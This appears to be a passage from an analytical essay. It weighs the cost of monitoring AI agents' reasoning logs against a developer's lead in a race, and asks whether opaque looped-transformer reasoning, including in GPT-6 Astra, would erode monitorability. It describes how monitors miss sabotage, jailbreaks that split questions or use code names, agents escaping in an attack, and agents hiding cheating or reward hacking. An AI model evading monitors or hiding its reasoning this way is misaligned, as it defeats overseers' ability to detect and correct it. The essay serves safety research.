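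Progress may also come in spurts. Cunningham and colleagues describe a two-part training process in which AI can improve only one part. If both parts use the same amount of computing power and AI improves its part until it needs almost none, the whole process becomes only about twice as efficient. The leader then has to wait for progress on the other part, and a rival that makes the same improvement a month later catches up.

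### How long leads have lasted

So far, companies have held the lead only briefly. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that first place "changed hands again" when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an independent comparison that both companies cite. If early leads reliably grew, the same company would stay in front.

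In May 2026, Edwards and Emberson of Epoch AI estimated that open models, which anyone can download and run, were four months behind the best closed models. If developers of open models were its only rivals, a leader 12 months from the finish could give up 25% of its speed and still tie with them. In practice it could probably give up much less, because other companies with closed models are closer behind.

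These comparisons cover only models that companies have released, while self-improvement would begin with models still in use only inside the company. A developer could therefore build up a lead that didn't appear in any public ranking. A four-month lag also becomes a larger gap in capability as progress gets faster. If the leaders now improve twice as fast as they did a year ago, the same lag leaves a rival twice as far behind in capability as it would have then.

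Whether leads stay short depends partly on how quickly ideas spread. Burtsev compares three laboratories that keep their discoveries mostly to themselves with three that learn a lot from each other. The gaps between the secretive laboratories widen gradually as differences in their internal progress add up. In the open group, no laboratory's self-improvement loop is strong enough to sustain itself, but an advance at one speeds up the rest, so the whole group accelerates. In his illustration, the open group takes 2.8 years to go from human-level AI to superintelligence, and the first of the closed laboratories takes 6.1. He chose the numbers to show how the mechanism works, so they aren't forecasts. Still, leaks and imitation could shrink a leader's advantage while leaving everyone less time to make AI safe.

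A limit on self-improvement would also let followers catch up. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) argues that self-improvement might stop well below the highest possible intelligence, for example at the limit of what neural networks or silicon chips can do. If the leader reached such a limit, a rival a month behind with similar technology would reach it a month later. A rival that started later with a different approach might even have a higher limit and overtake the leader.

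### When a lead becomes decisive

A leader also has to turn better AI into power over its rivals. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (Wu, 2022), a student dissertation, examines the philosopher Nick Bostrom's case for a decisive lead. Bostrom, who co-developed the Armstrong model, argues that an AI project could expand without the conflicts of interest that slow down large human organisations, and without disloyal employees to leak its secrets. He adds that even a rival that learned how the leader had succeeded might need so long to change its approach that the leader could disable it first.

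Wu replies that a breakthrough takes time to become useful. Scientists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, but the United States tested the first atomic bomb only in 1945, and having the bomb did not give it control of the world. Rivals also have an easier task, because they only have to resist the leader. These objections are reasonable, but the bomb could be developed only as fast as human engineers and factories allowed, and a superintelligent system attacking computer networks might need neither.

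In the growth model, a leader might have little time to use its advantage. At month 11.9 in the table, the untaxed developer is about seven times as capable as its rival, but the rival will reach the same level 19 days later. By then the leader will be more capable still, unless it has reached a ceiling. The advantage is decisive only if the leader can use those 19 days to do something its rival can't undo, such as disabling the rival's data centers.

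The size of the leader's advantage depends largely on which tasks its AI improves at. Cunningham and colleagues think self-improvement is more likely at first in tasks whose results computers can check quickly, such as mathematics and software. An AI could get much better at these without improving as much at running a company or fighting a war. Chan and colleagues add that developing new technologies may still require slow experiments and scarce materials. But hacking is largely a software task, and Chan and colleagues think a state could turn a modest lead in it into a decisive one. It therefore seems possible for a state to gain a decisive lead in cyberspace long before it leads in every field.

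### A bigger prize, and more to do with a month

A sharp advantage makes winning more valuable and losing more frightening, which gives every developer more reason to cut precautions. But it may also let the leader take some precautions without being overtaken. In the Armstrong model, where the leader's safety level is its capability lead divided by its enmity, these effects can cancel out. If self-improvement doubles the leader's capability lead from 0.2 to 0.4 but also doubles enmity from 0.5 to 1, its safety level stays at 0.4.

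A wider capability gap doesn't give the leader more calendar time, but the leader may get more done in the time it has. A developer one month ahead can spend one month on safety whether it is 1.2 times or seven times as capable as its rival. If its AI systems did safety research at ten times today's pace, they could do ten months' work in that month. Some of the work would not speed up as much, especially if people had to understand the results before trusting them.

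The leader would also have to trust the AI systems doing the research, and an explanation log could be most useful for establishing that trust. If the leader can't tell whether its systems are sabotaging the safety work, ten months' worth of their results may be of little use. A log that lets it detect sabotage may justify giving up a good part of its lead.

Chan and colleagues warn, as Katzke and Futerman do, that other states might act before anyone gained a decisive lead. A leader that planned to spend its last month on safety might therefore have to defend its data centers during that month, or convince its rivals that it would not use its advantage against them.

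## What recording and checking an AI's reasoning costs

A developer with a one-month lead and a year of work left can give up about 8% of its speed and still finish first. Explanation logging could slow it by much less than that or much more, depending mainly on how often a monitor reads the log and whether the agent has to wait for the monitor. Storing the log costs almost nothing, but reading it can cost from under 1% to more than 100% of the agent's own cost. OpenAI appears to be the only leading developer that has published a percentage for this kind of monitoring, an estimate of roughly 20%.

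### Storing the text

Suppose a developer's agents write a trillion tokens a day. A token averages about four characters of English, or four bytes, so a day's log takes up about 4 terabytes. At an assumed price of 2 cents per gigabyte per month, storing that log costs about $80 a month. If the developer kept every log, after a year it would hold 1,460 terabytes and pay about $29,000 a month for storage.

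Producing the tokens costs far more than storing them. ITPro's *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens* (2026) cites an index of token prices that fell from over $2 per million in June 2026 to 99 cents on September 5. At the September price, a trillion tokens cost $990,000. Storing them for a year costs $960, or about 0.1% as much. The developer would also want to keep the files the agents read and the results of the commands they ran. If that made the log ten times as long, storage would add about 1% to the cost of producing the tokens.

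### Reading it once, or ten times

Suppose an agent writes 100,000 tokens during a task at $20 per million, for a total of $2. Checking the whole record with a monitor that costs 50 cents per million tokens adds 5 cents, or 2.5%. A stronger monitor at $4 per million adds 40 cents, or 20%.

This covers one reading after the agent has finished. To catch trouble earlier, the monitor has to read at intervals, rereading the earlier text each time to make sense of the new text. With ten evenly spaced checks of a 100,000-token record, it reads 10,000 tokens, then 20,000, and so on up to 100,000, for a total of 550,000 tokens, or 5.5 full readings. In general, *n* checks require (*n* + 1)/2 full readings, so 100 checks would require about 50.

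Caching removes most of this expense. A transformer's work on each token depends only on the tokens before it, so if text has only been added at the end, the monitor can reuse its saved work on everything earlier. If reused text costs a tenth of the normal price, the ten checks cost as much as reading 145,000 tokens, or 1.45 full readings.

| Monitor's price per million tokens | One reading | Ten checks | Ten checks with caching |
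|---|---|---|---|
| $0.50 (assumed) | 2.5% | 14% | 4% |
| $0.99 (index price, September 2026) | 5% | 27% | 7% |
| $4 (assumed) | 20% | 110% | 29% |

The percentages are shares of the agent's $2 cost and leave out the monitor's own writing, which is long if it reasons before giving its verdict. If the monitor wrote 2,000 tokens at each of the ten checks, at $20 per million tokens, it would add another 20%. The monitor may also have to read long files that the agent opened, which would add to the cost.

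A developer could save money by showing the monitor only the newest part of the record, but a harmful plan may look harmless when split into parts. Anthropic found this problem when people tried to misuse its models. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who scattered the words of a forbidden question through a computer program and told the model to put them back together. Others had the model use innocuous code names for chemicals, so a filter that checked only the answer missed the harmful content.

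### Reading only part of it

Reading only one transcript in 20 cuts the cost of monitoring to a twentieth, so a single reading by the $4 monitor would add 1% instead of 20%. But a random sample of that size would have a 95% chance of missing a single act of sabotage among a million runs.

A first filter that uses little compute can screen everything and pass on only what seems suspicious. The kind that uses the least is an activation probe, a simple formula that scores the numbers a model has already computed while writing. In an example from Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while even a small separate model needs about 8 billion. The probe in Anthropic's system sends about 5.5% of traffic to a check that uses more compute. If a probe for AI agents sent on the same share, the worst figure in the table would fall from 110% to about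 6%.

However, a monitor can't catch anything that the filter fails to pass on. OpenAI deals with this partly by sampling, as NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* (2026) explains. Its system has four layers:

- Probes look for worrying patterns in the model's internal activity. OpenAI also sends a random 5% of the activity they pass to the next layer.
- A reviewing model reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and use of tools.
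- If that looks suspicious, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened. It can read the agent's earlier transcripts and run code.
- For sensitive work, another investigator compares the transcripts with network logs and other outside evidence before deciding whether to alert a person.

If the probes flagged 5.5% of activity, the random sample would bring the reviewing model's share to about 10%. But OpenAI sends its most advanced reinforcement learning runs and the internal use of Codex, its coding agent, straight to the reviewing model, without the probes. NDTV Profit attributes this to the probes' sensitivity, which probably means they would raise too many false alarms. So the probes, the cheapest filter, don't save OpenAI money on the work that matters most in a race to self-improving AI.

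The number of false alarms also determines how much the later layers cost. The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack cost about $300 per transcript in computing. Spending that much on one in every 10,000 of the $2 runs would add 1.5% to the average cost of a run, and spending it on one in every 1,000 would add 15%. Most investigations should cost less, because the Hugging Face transcripts were unusually long.

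Having people review alerts need not be a large expense. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that an earlier OpenAI monitor covered tens of millions of internal coding sessions in five months. About 1,000 triggered moderate alerts, and no real session triggered the highest level. If each alert took an hour to review, one or two people could have handled them all. A monitor that wrongly flagged 3.8% of honest runs, as METR's detector did, would have produced at least 380,000 alerts. However, the low number of alerts doesn't show how much OpenAI's monitor missed.

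### OpenAI's 20%

OpenAI estimates in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors. Inference means running a model, as opposed to training it. The percentage varies substantially between kinds of work.

The 20% figure is relative to the computing power used for the inference that OpenAI monitors. Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* (2026), an article from a Spanish technology site, points out that OpenAI is not spending 20% of its chips, budget or staff on monitoring. The burden on the whole company depends on how much of its computing power goes to monitored inference. If the share is half, monitoring requires 10% more computing power in total, and a company that couldn't get more chips would have to do about 9% less work.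 If all its computing were monitored inference, it would do about 17% less.

Part of training also counts as inference, because OpenAI monitors a model's tool-using attempts at tasks during reinforcement learning. A company that spends most of its computing power on reinforcement learning and research agents could therefore bear a large part of the 20%.

Alexander's method, which converts computing power into time, puts 10% at about three weeks of growth and 20% at about six. But research also depends on people and ideas, so it may slow by less than computing power does. If research speed rises with the square root of computing power, a company that did 9% less computing would be about 5% slower, which a one-month lead could make up for. With 17% less, it would be about 9% slower, slightly more than that lead could make up for.

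The cost per researcher seems modest. According to ITPro, OpenAI's researchers each use about $600 worth of tokens a day. Adding 20% would cost $120 a day, or $30,000 over a year of 250 working days. For the few who use $7,000 worth a day, the same increase would cost $350,000 a year.

The only estimate comes from OpenAI itself and describes a system that was then a few weeks old and has since changed. The 20% figure also leaves out the engineers who build the monitor and any work that stops because of an alarm. OpenAI says that securing its research environments brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but securing them includes isolating agents from the internet, which a company might need to do even without a log.

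OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on September 3, says the company also monitors all external use of Astra that involves tools, "with significant compute cost", but gives no percentage. The system is similar to the internal one, so 20% is a reasonable first guess, but the external version doesn't routinely send suspicious cases to OpenAI's own reviewers. Astra's reasoning is also harder to monitor than its predecessor's, so OpenAI may be spending more on monitoring while learning less from each transcript.

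In an August interview quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, OpenAI's Altman confirmed that the company had moved "a lot of compute" to alignment research and the new monitoring systems. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November the company was monitoring its frontier models in most internal and external settings. OpenAI probably would not have extended the system to its main product if it had found the cost ruinous. But it made these choices soon after a very public accident, and it might be less willing to spend as much on monitoring and alignment research if memory of the accident fades or a rival catches up.

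### When the agent has to wait

Most of OpenAI's checks run while the agent works, and NDTV Profit reports that training doesn't have to wait for every investigation to finish. If a developer makes its agents wait for checks, the delay depends on how many steps the developer pauses and for how long.

Suppose each step of an agent's work takes 30 seconds, including the time to run its commands. If a check delays every step by three seconds, the work takes 10% longer. If the developer checks only the one step in 20 that could do lasting damage, such as deleting files or sending data outside the company, the work takes 0.5% longer.

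A person takes much longer than a model to check a step. If one step in 1,000 waits 30 minutes for a person to review it, the average step takes 1.8 seconds longer, which slows the agent by 6%. Using a fast model for most checks and people for rare cases therefore saves time only if the model raises few false alarms.

The monitor can also read while the agent is still writing. Anthropic's classifiers examine a model's answer in batches as it appears, so little remains to check when the answer is finished. An agent might do harmless work, such as reading documentation, while it waits for the monitor to approve a risky action.

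Checking an agent's actions after it takes them is often good enough. When OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face attack through its new system, the alert came about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, long before the breach, so making every action wait for a check would have gained little. But an agent that needed only a few minutes to destroy data or copy an unreleased model would have finished before the alert.

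Delayed checking has another advantage in training. If a model gets a lower reward whenever its reasoning reveals cheating, it may learn to hide the cheating instead of stopping. OpenAI has seen agents do this, so when a monitor flags a run, it leaves the reward unchanged and keeps the run in the training data. This means the company may knowingly reward some cheating. It can still fix the task that made the cheating possible, but the 20% doesn't include the engineers' time this takes.

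### Paying for a model that writes more down

All this assumes that the agent's reasoning is worth reading. Keeping it that way may involve a "monitorability tax", which OpenAI researchers tried to measure in their December 2025 paper "Monitoring Monitorability".

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) presents 13 evaluations of three kinds, covering 24 environments. Some change one thing in a model's surroundings, such as adding a hint, and test whether a monitor can tell why the model's behavior changed. Others use problems with only a few possible solutions, such as a proof that needs one of two theorems, and test whether the monitor can identify the one the model used. The rest test whether the monitor can predict a measurable property of the result, such as whether a program cheats its tests.

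The score is the true positive rate multiplied by the true negative rate, so a monitor can't score well by giving the same verdict every time. If a monitor catches 90% of the runs that used a hint and clears 80% of those that didn't, it scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A monitor that flags every run catches every run that used a hint but clears none of the others, so it scores 0. Flipping a coin scores 0.25.

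A monitor with a good score can still be expensive to run. One that catches 90% of sabotage and clears 90% of harmless runs scores 0.81, but if only one run in 10,000 contains sabotage, it will raise about 1,000 false alarms for each real case.

In almost every setting, monitors that read the chain of thought did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and answers. Most of the models were fairly easy to monitor, especially when they reasoned for longer. However, monitors did very badly on one test, which measured whether a model's reasoning reveals that it is telling users what they want to hear.

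When the researchers let a monitor think for longer, its score also improved faster if it could read the chain of thought of the model it was checking, OpenAI's o4-mini. Reasoning logs may therefore give a developer more protection for the same amount of computation. These tests used models from 2025, however, and in the UK AI Security Institute's later simulation with Astra, the monitor missed more violations after reading the full reasoning.

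To measure the tax, the researchers trained a family of models, varying the computing power used in initial training by up to a factor of about 100. They gave all the models the same further training in mathematics, science and coding, then tested each at several levels of reasoning effort. This let them compare large models that reasoned briefly with smaller ones that reasoned at length and got about as many answers right.

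The smaller models were generally easier to monitor. A large model does more computation for each token it writes, so it can do more of its reasoning without writing it down and needs fewer written steps than a small model to reach the same result.

In an invented example, a large model solves 70% of a set of problems with one unit of computing power, and a smaller, more readable model needs two units to do the same. With two units, the large model might solve 73%. A developer that chooses the smaller model can count the tax as either the extra unit of computing power needed to reach 70% or the three percentage points lost when both models use two units. OpenAI describes the loss of capability as small and the gain in monitorability as large.

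A small loss on a test might matter a lot in a race if those last few problems were the ones that led to a better AI. If an agent really cost twice as much to run, the extra computing would be a far larger burden than the 20% for monitoring it. The smaller model also writes a longer log, so the monitor has more to read.

OpenAI's researchers give several reasons for caution. They trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one didn't fit the pattern well, which might be chance. They measured capability on mathematics, science and coding, the same subjects they trained on, so the trade-off could differ on unfamiliar tasks. They also didn't account for how long each model takes to answer. A small model writes each token faster but writes more of them, so it could finish before or after the large one. Inc. Russia, reporting on OpenAI's later research, warns that longer reasoning can raise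 costs and completion times for companies that handle millions of requests.

A developer may be able to make reasoning somewhat more readable without changing models. OpenAI's researchers asked models follow-up questions such as "Did you do something sketchy?" and gave the monitor the new chain of thought. This generally improved the score, particularly when the model had reasoned only briefly at first. The new reasoning helped more than the model's answer to the question. The extra expense would be small if a developer asked only about suspicious cases, but OpenAI calls these results preliminary.

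OpenAI has since released some of the evaluations and the code for the score so that other developers can report how monitorable their models are. If developers also published what they gave up to reach each score, outsiders could compare these sacrifices across companies.

### Whether engineering brings the costs down

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers provide the best record of how a similar cost has changed over time. These filters are trained to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Attackers try to get past them with jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into answering questions it should refuse. *Constitutional Classifiers* (January 2025) reported that the first practical version added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and made it refuse an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations.

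A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues compared four newer designs. They paid people to attack each one with eight dangerous questions, and counted an attack as serious if it got reasonably detailed answers to more than five.

| System | Cost relative to the previous generation | Serious attacks per million attempts | Ordinary queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
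| One classifier that reads question and answer together | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, larger one if needed | 28% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, classifier if needed | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The 3.5% is a share of the previous generation's cost, not of the cost of running the model. If the previous generation cost about as much as the January 2025 version, the latest design adds a little under 1% to the model's running cost.

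Reading questions and answers together closed the gap that attackers had used, but took 50% more compute. Newer models and more efficient software then cut the main classifier's compute to about a third. Most of the remaining savings came from using it less. In the third design, a model a third of its size reads everything and passes about 10% on to it, so the two together use 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the compute the main classifier would need to read everything. Replacing the small model with a probe that needs almost no compute and passes on 5.5% reduces this to about 0.055, an eighth as much.

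The researchers found one serious attack on the final design in about 198,000 attempts. They would have expected about four at the previous generation's rate. These counts are too small to prove that the cheaper system is safer, but they give no sign that the savings weakened it.

Training on human feedback is an older example. When OpenAI used it in 2022 to make GPT-3 follow instructions, the model got worse at some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation. OpenAI recovered most of the loss by mixing text like the model's original training data into the new training. Anthropic found the same year that such training made small models less capable but larger ones slightly more capable. The loss came largely from a fault in the method, and developers could fix it and keep the safety benefit.

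The cost of reading logs may not fall the way the cost of Anthropic's filters has, even though the same techniques apply. The filters look for a few well-defined kinds of dangerous information, while an agent can misbehave in ways nobody has thought of. *AI safety at the frontier*, a monthly review of research, notes that Anthropic and Google DeepMind both use probes against misuse by people, and that neither system deals with models that learn during training to evade a probe. OpenAI is still testing whether its probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehavior, so it sends the random 5% to the next layer.

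Cheaper tokens won't necessarily lower the percentage that monitoring adds to costs either. When the index price halved between June and September, both agents and monitors became cheaper to run. If both prices fall by half, monitoring still adds 20%. The percentage falls only if developers can read less of the log or if monitors get cheaper relative to the agents they check. A more capable agent may need a more capable and more expensive monitor.

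Engineers may find the monitorability tax harder to reduce than the cost of running a monitor. They can stop a monitor from rereading the same page without losing anything, but a larger model is useful partly because it can work things out without writing them down.

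## Whether less readable reasoning is enough of an advantage to displace it

The largest drawback of explanation logging may be that it requires an AI to reason in readable text. If a model that reasons without text is much more capable than one that writes its reasoning down, a developer who keeps the log gives up that extra capability.

Korbak and 40 co-authors, including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, warned in 2025 that readable reasoning might not last, calling the chance to monitor a chain of thought "fragile". Heavier training that rewards only final answers might make models drift away from ordinary English, and a developer might make the chain of thought unreliable by training it to look acceptable. New architectures might also let models reason at length without writing anything. Korbak and colleagues suggest that a developer consider whether to use such an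 architecture and, if it releases the model, explain its decision in the system card, but a company in a race could do both and still go ahead.

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the 41, had already imagined how that might happen in *AI 2027*, a scenario he and four co-authors published in April 2025. In it, a fictional American company called OpenBrain is racing a Chinese rival. In 2027 OpenBrain lets its AI carry its internal state from one step to the next instead of reasoning only in text. The AI becomes much better at research, but the staff can no longer simply read what it is thinking. The scenario has two endings: in one, the company becomes alarmed and returns to models that reason in readable text, and in the other it keeps racing and people lose control of AI.

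The scenario assumes that opaque reasoning brings a large advantage. Experiments with looped transformers give some idea of how large it might be.

### How a looped transformer works

A looped transformer uses some of its layers several times for each token, where an ordinary one uses each layer once. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built one called Huginn, which works like this:

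1. Two opening layers turn the text so far into numbers.
2. The model fills a second set of numbers, its working state, with random values.
3. Four middle layers combine the working state with the output of the opening layers to produce a new state.
4. The same four layers repeat this as many times as the developer chooses, each time starting from the latest state.
5. Two closing layers turn the final state into a prediction of the next token.

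Huginn has only eight layers, but it repeats the middle four. With 32 loops, each token passes through 2 + (4 × 32) + 2 = 132 layers, and with 64 loops, 260. This happens before the model writes each token, so nobody can read the steps in between. The model can still write a chain of thought, but it can do more work between written tokens.

The loops can also carry far more information than text. Huginn picks each token from a vocabulary of 65,536, so a token carries at most 16 bits. The state it passes from loop to loop has 5,280 numbers per token, which at 16 bits each is about 84,000 bits, over 5,000 times as many. Much of that capacity may be redundant, but the difference helps explain why reducing every step of reasoning to a word seems wasteful to Geiping and colleagues.

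However, if a model loops its whole stack, each extra loop takes about as much computation as writing another token. A model that loops four times and writes 100 tokens uses roughly as much computation as an unlooped model of the same size that writes 400. Opaque reasoning therefore gives a developer an advantage only if a pass that writes no token achieves more than one that does. Extra loops also make each token take longer, and in standard designs every loop needs its own stored record of the text, as *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) points out.

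### From 64 loops to two

Geiping and colleagues trained Huginn with a random number of loops, averaging 32, and tested it with up to 64. On a set of grade-school math problems, it solved none with one loop and 35% to 42% with 32, depending on how strictly the researchers marked the answers. Harder tasks gained the most from extra loops. On a test of choosing the most likely continuation of a passage, Huginn did almost as well with eight loops as with more.

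These gains took a lot of computing power. Huginn has 3.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns, but training it took about as much computation per token as training an ordinary model with 32 billion. On most general tests it roughly matched OLMo-7B, an ordinary model with 7 billion parameters. Training computation is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so Huginn used about one and a half times as much as OLMo-7B (32 billion × 0.8 trillion tokens, against 7 billion × 2.5 trillion). Huginn was much better at mathematics, but its training data was also weighted heavily towards mathematics and code. The researchers could do only one large training run, so a company might have got better results from the same design.

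*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes Ouro, a family of models that use four loops. Versions with 1.4 billion and 2.6 billion parameters matched ordinary models with 4 billion and 8 billion, respectively, on most tests. Looping saves memory because there are fewer parameters to store, but it doesn't save computation. Four passes through 2.6 billion parameters take about as much computation as one pass through 10.4 billion, so the ordinary 8-billion-parameter model needs less computation per token.

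Ouro gained most from its second loop, and got worse when the researchers ran it for more than the four loops it had practised in training:

| Loops | Ouro 1.4B on a general knowledge test | Ouro 2.6B reasoning model on competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 2% |
| 2 | 60% | 41% |
| 3 | 67% | 51% |
| 4 | 67% | 50% |
| 6 | 66% | 46% |
| 8 | 64% | 24% |

A fair test for a race has to give the ordinary model the same resources. In *Loop the Loopies!*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) matched the models on time per training step. Their Loopie models are mixtures of experts, which contain many small networks and use only a few of them for each token. The 20-billion-parameter Loopie, which loops twice, started behind an ordinary 30-billion-parameter model but overtook it after about 600 billion tokens of training. Looping required about 42% more computation per token, but storing fewer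 layers freed memory, which let the chips run more efficiently. Gao and colleagues found that the benefit of looping shrank quickly after the second loop.

*SMELT* (2026), by researchers at Tsinghua University, ByteDance and elsewhere, has the strictest comparison, matching looped and ordinary models on computation per token, total parameters and the memory needed for the text. Looping the middle half of the layers twice saved 6.8% to 10.0% of training computation when training used 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, and 14.7% to 18.0% when it used ten times as many. Three or four loops did worse than two, because the developer has to make the model narrower to offset each extra loop.

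The saving seems to grow with scale, but nobody has shown that it keeps growing. *SMELT*'s fitted curves imply a saving of 20% to 24% with another tenfold increase in computing, but in two of the three settings the plausible range is from zero to about half. Leading companies train with thousands of times more computing than the largest run in the study. The gain also depends on the design. *SMELT* cites work by Schwethelm and colleagues on models without experts, in which a block of layers looped twice was worth only 1.38 separate blocks but took as much computation to run as two, and the looped models did worse than unlooped ones at equal computation.

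Engineers may yet make more loops worthwhile. *Looping Beyond Twice* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that mixture-of-experts models waste later loops by choosing the same experts each time. The researchers gave each loop its own way of choosing experts and stopped the working state from growing out of control. Five loops then worked best, with nearly equal computation. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, fell from 18.36 to 16.54, but average test accuracy rose only from 38.84% to 39.53%. The largest model in the study had 1.7 billion parameters, so the result may not carry over to the systems that would matter in a race.

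Even where extra loops help, each one tends to help less than the last. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) fits accuracy with the formula

accuracy = α × log(D) + β,

where D is the number of layers a token passes through, counting repeats, and α and β are constants. Going from four loops to eight then adds as much accuracy as going from one to two, but takes four extra passes instead of one.

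### The price of stopping at a few loops

Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future ...*, reports that looped transformers can match ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. There were no savings close to that in any of the comparisons with matched resources. Ouro needed about two-thirds fewer parameters than the models it matched, so the figure may come from assuming that a smaller model uses less computing power.

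Alexander's method gives a rough estimate of how much time the measured savings would gain a developer in a race. If training computation grows fivefold a year, a 6.8% saving is worth about 16 days of growth and an 18% saving about 45 days. This gain comes once and doesn't accumulate every year as the effect of a permanent slowdown would. But a developer with a one-month lead could lose it by refusing a 45-day gain, at least if computing power alone set the pace. *SMELT*'s models also improved most at predicting code, which AI research agents spend much of their time writing.

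However, a developer can accept this gain and keep readable reasoning. The 20-billion-parameter Loopie passes each token through 54 layers, counting repeats, while the ordinary model it beat has 48. In *SMELT*'s worked example, looping raises the number of layers from 12 to 18. Models like these still have to write out long chains of reasoning, because they can't fit them into the computation between two tokens. So a developer who stops at a few loops to keep reasoning readable gives up only the further gain from more loops. There was no such gain in *SMELT*, and it was modest in the small models of He and colleagues.

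If the gain kept growing, so that every doubling of the loops saved another 18% of computation, a model with 32 loops would need only 45% as much computation as a model with two (0.82⁴). That saving is equivalent to about six months of growth, and a developer with a one-month lead could not give it up and expect to stay ahead. No published experiment has found such a pattern, but a company that found one would have a strong reason to keep it secret.

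Other architectures might bring larger gains. A looped transformer writes a token after finishing its loops, so the number of loops limits how far it can reason unseen. The AI in *AI 2027* has no such limit, because it carries its internal state forward from token to token. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, describes an August 2026 paper on a model that does something similar, the "full-bandwidth transformer". A billion-parameter version solved mathematics problems with shorter written reasoning and no loss of accuracy. But that reduction in length disappeared once the researchers had trained the model to follow instructions, and they didn't check whether a larger ordinary model would have done as well.

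Developers might also want opaque reasoning for secrecy. Kahn notes that it makes a model harder to copy by training another model on its output, as American companies accuse Chinese companies of doing. But a company can also protect itself by hiding the reasoning from customers. Raschka points out that OpenAI has hidden most of its models' reasoning from users since its first reasoning model, so it can keep a full log for its own monitors without giving it to rivals.

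### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

In early September 2026, The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in the soon-to-be-released GPT-6 Astra. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that if the report was true, the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, told Kahn that the move was "potentially reckless" because investigators had relied on chains of thought to work out what happened in the Hugging Face attack.

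Pachocki replied that the depth of computation in OpenAI's frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Depth here is the number of dependent steps a model can carry out between tokens. He said he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability" set off by confused reporting. The Information itself had reported that OpenAI was limiting the technique to keep the chain of thought legible.

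Pachocki doesn't say in his statement whether Astra loops. Raschka thinks it probably does, but notes that a model with twice as many ordinary layers would fit the statement equally well. He also suspects that better training and data explain most of Astra's performance. If he is right, a rival could match Astra without looping, and Astra is only weak evidence that competition forces companies to adopt looping.

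A model's total depth probably matters more to someone reading its log than how the developer achieves that depth. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, a forum post that reviews the dispute, argues that a model with 32 layers looped twice should be no harder to monitor than one with 64 layers and no loops. It guesses that Astra has three or four loops. If Pachocki's figure is right, OpenAI did not give up as much readable reasoning as *AI 2027* imagines.

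Raschka goes further and doubts that looping does much to obscure reasoning. A looped model still writes a chain of thought one token at a time, as Huginn did in some of its mathematics tests. It may write less because it makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less often. He notes that of two earlier OpenAI models, the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna uses about 80% more tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol to do equally well, yet he doesn't think many people worry that Sol is much less interpretable.

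Raschka is right that looping doesn't remove the text. But a model only has to write its reasoning down when a problem needs more steps than it can carry out between tokens, and extra depth leaves fewer such problems. His comparison with Sol and Luna is also less reassuring than he suggests. It supports the view that looping is no worse than other ways of adding depth, but those may make models harder to monitor too. OpenAI's own study of the monitorability tax found that larger models were generally harder to monitor than smaller ones that performed equally well.

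Monitors might also be able to read some of what happens inside the loops. Ouro can produce a provisional next token after every loop, and Zhu and colleagues report that its intermediate results agree with its final answers better than a written chain of thought does. That could show when a model settled on an answer, but it would not show the model's reasons, which a monitor needs.

### Whether the limit would hold

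Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, is less reassured. According to Tech Brew's *Astra's black box problem*, he warned that recurrent depth could be "the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". He welcomed Pachocki's openness about Astra's depth, but pointed out that the statement would also be true of a model with a "dial" that OpenAI had set low and could easily turn up. He asked whether a little extra training would let Astra use many more loops, whether the design would make much greater depth the natural next step for OpenAI's future models, and whether Astra could already do far more unwritten reasoning than its predecessors.

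Published experiments show that some models can make use of extra loops, but not all. Huginn could use 64 because its training had varied the number. Without further training, Ouro's larger reasoning model did worse on competition mathematics with more loops, scoring 50% at four and 24% at eight. If Astra does loop, OpenAI could answer much of Greenblatt's question by publishing the model's test scores at several loop counts.

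Being able to change how many loops a model runs would matter most near the end of a race. A company with an ordinary transformer has to train a new model to get more depth, which can take months and gives staff time to object. A company that could simply add loops could keep its model's reasoning readable for years, then give that up in an afternoon when a rival was about to overtake it. More loops would make the model slower and more expensive to run, so the company would add them only if the extra capability were worth it.

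Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute doubts that a limit on depth is very reassuring, even if a company keeps to it. He has been consulting specialists in circuit complexity, the study of what a computation can achieve with a given number of steps. So far they agree that a limit rules out very little unless it is very low, and he calls a limit in the hundreds "a fake bound". He was criticising an argument he expected OpenAI to make, that a looped model is safe as long as it writes a token every so often.

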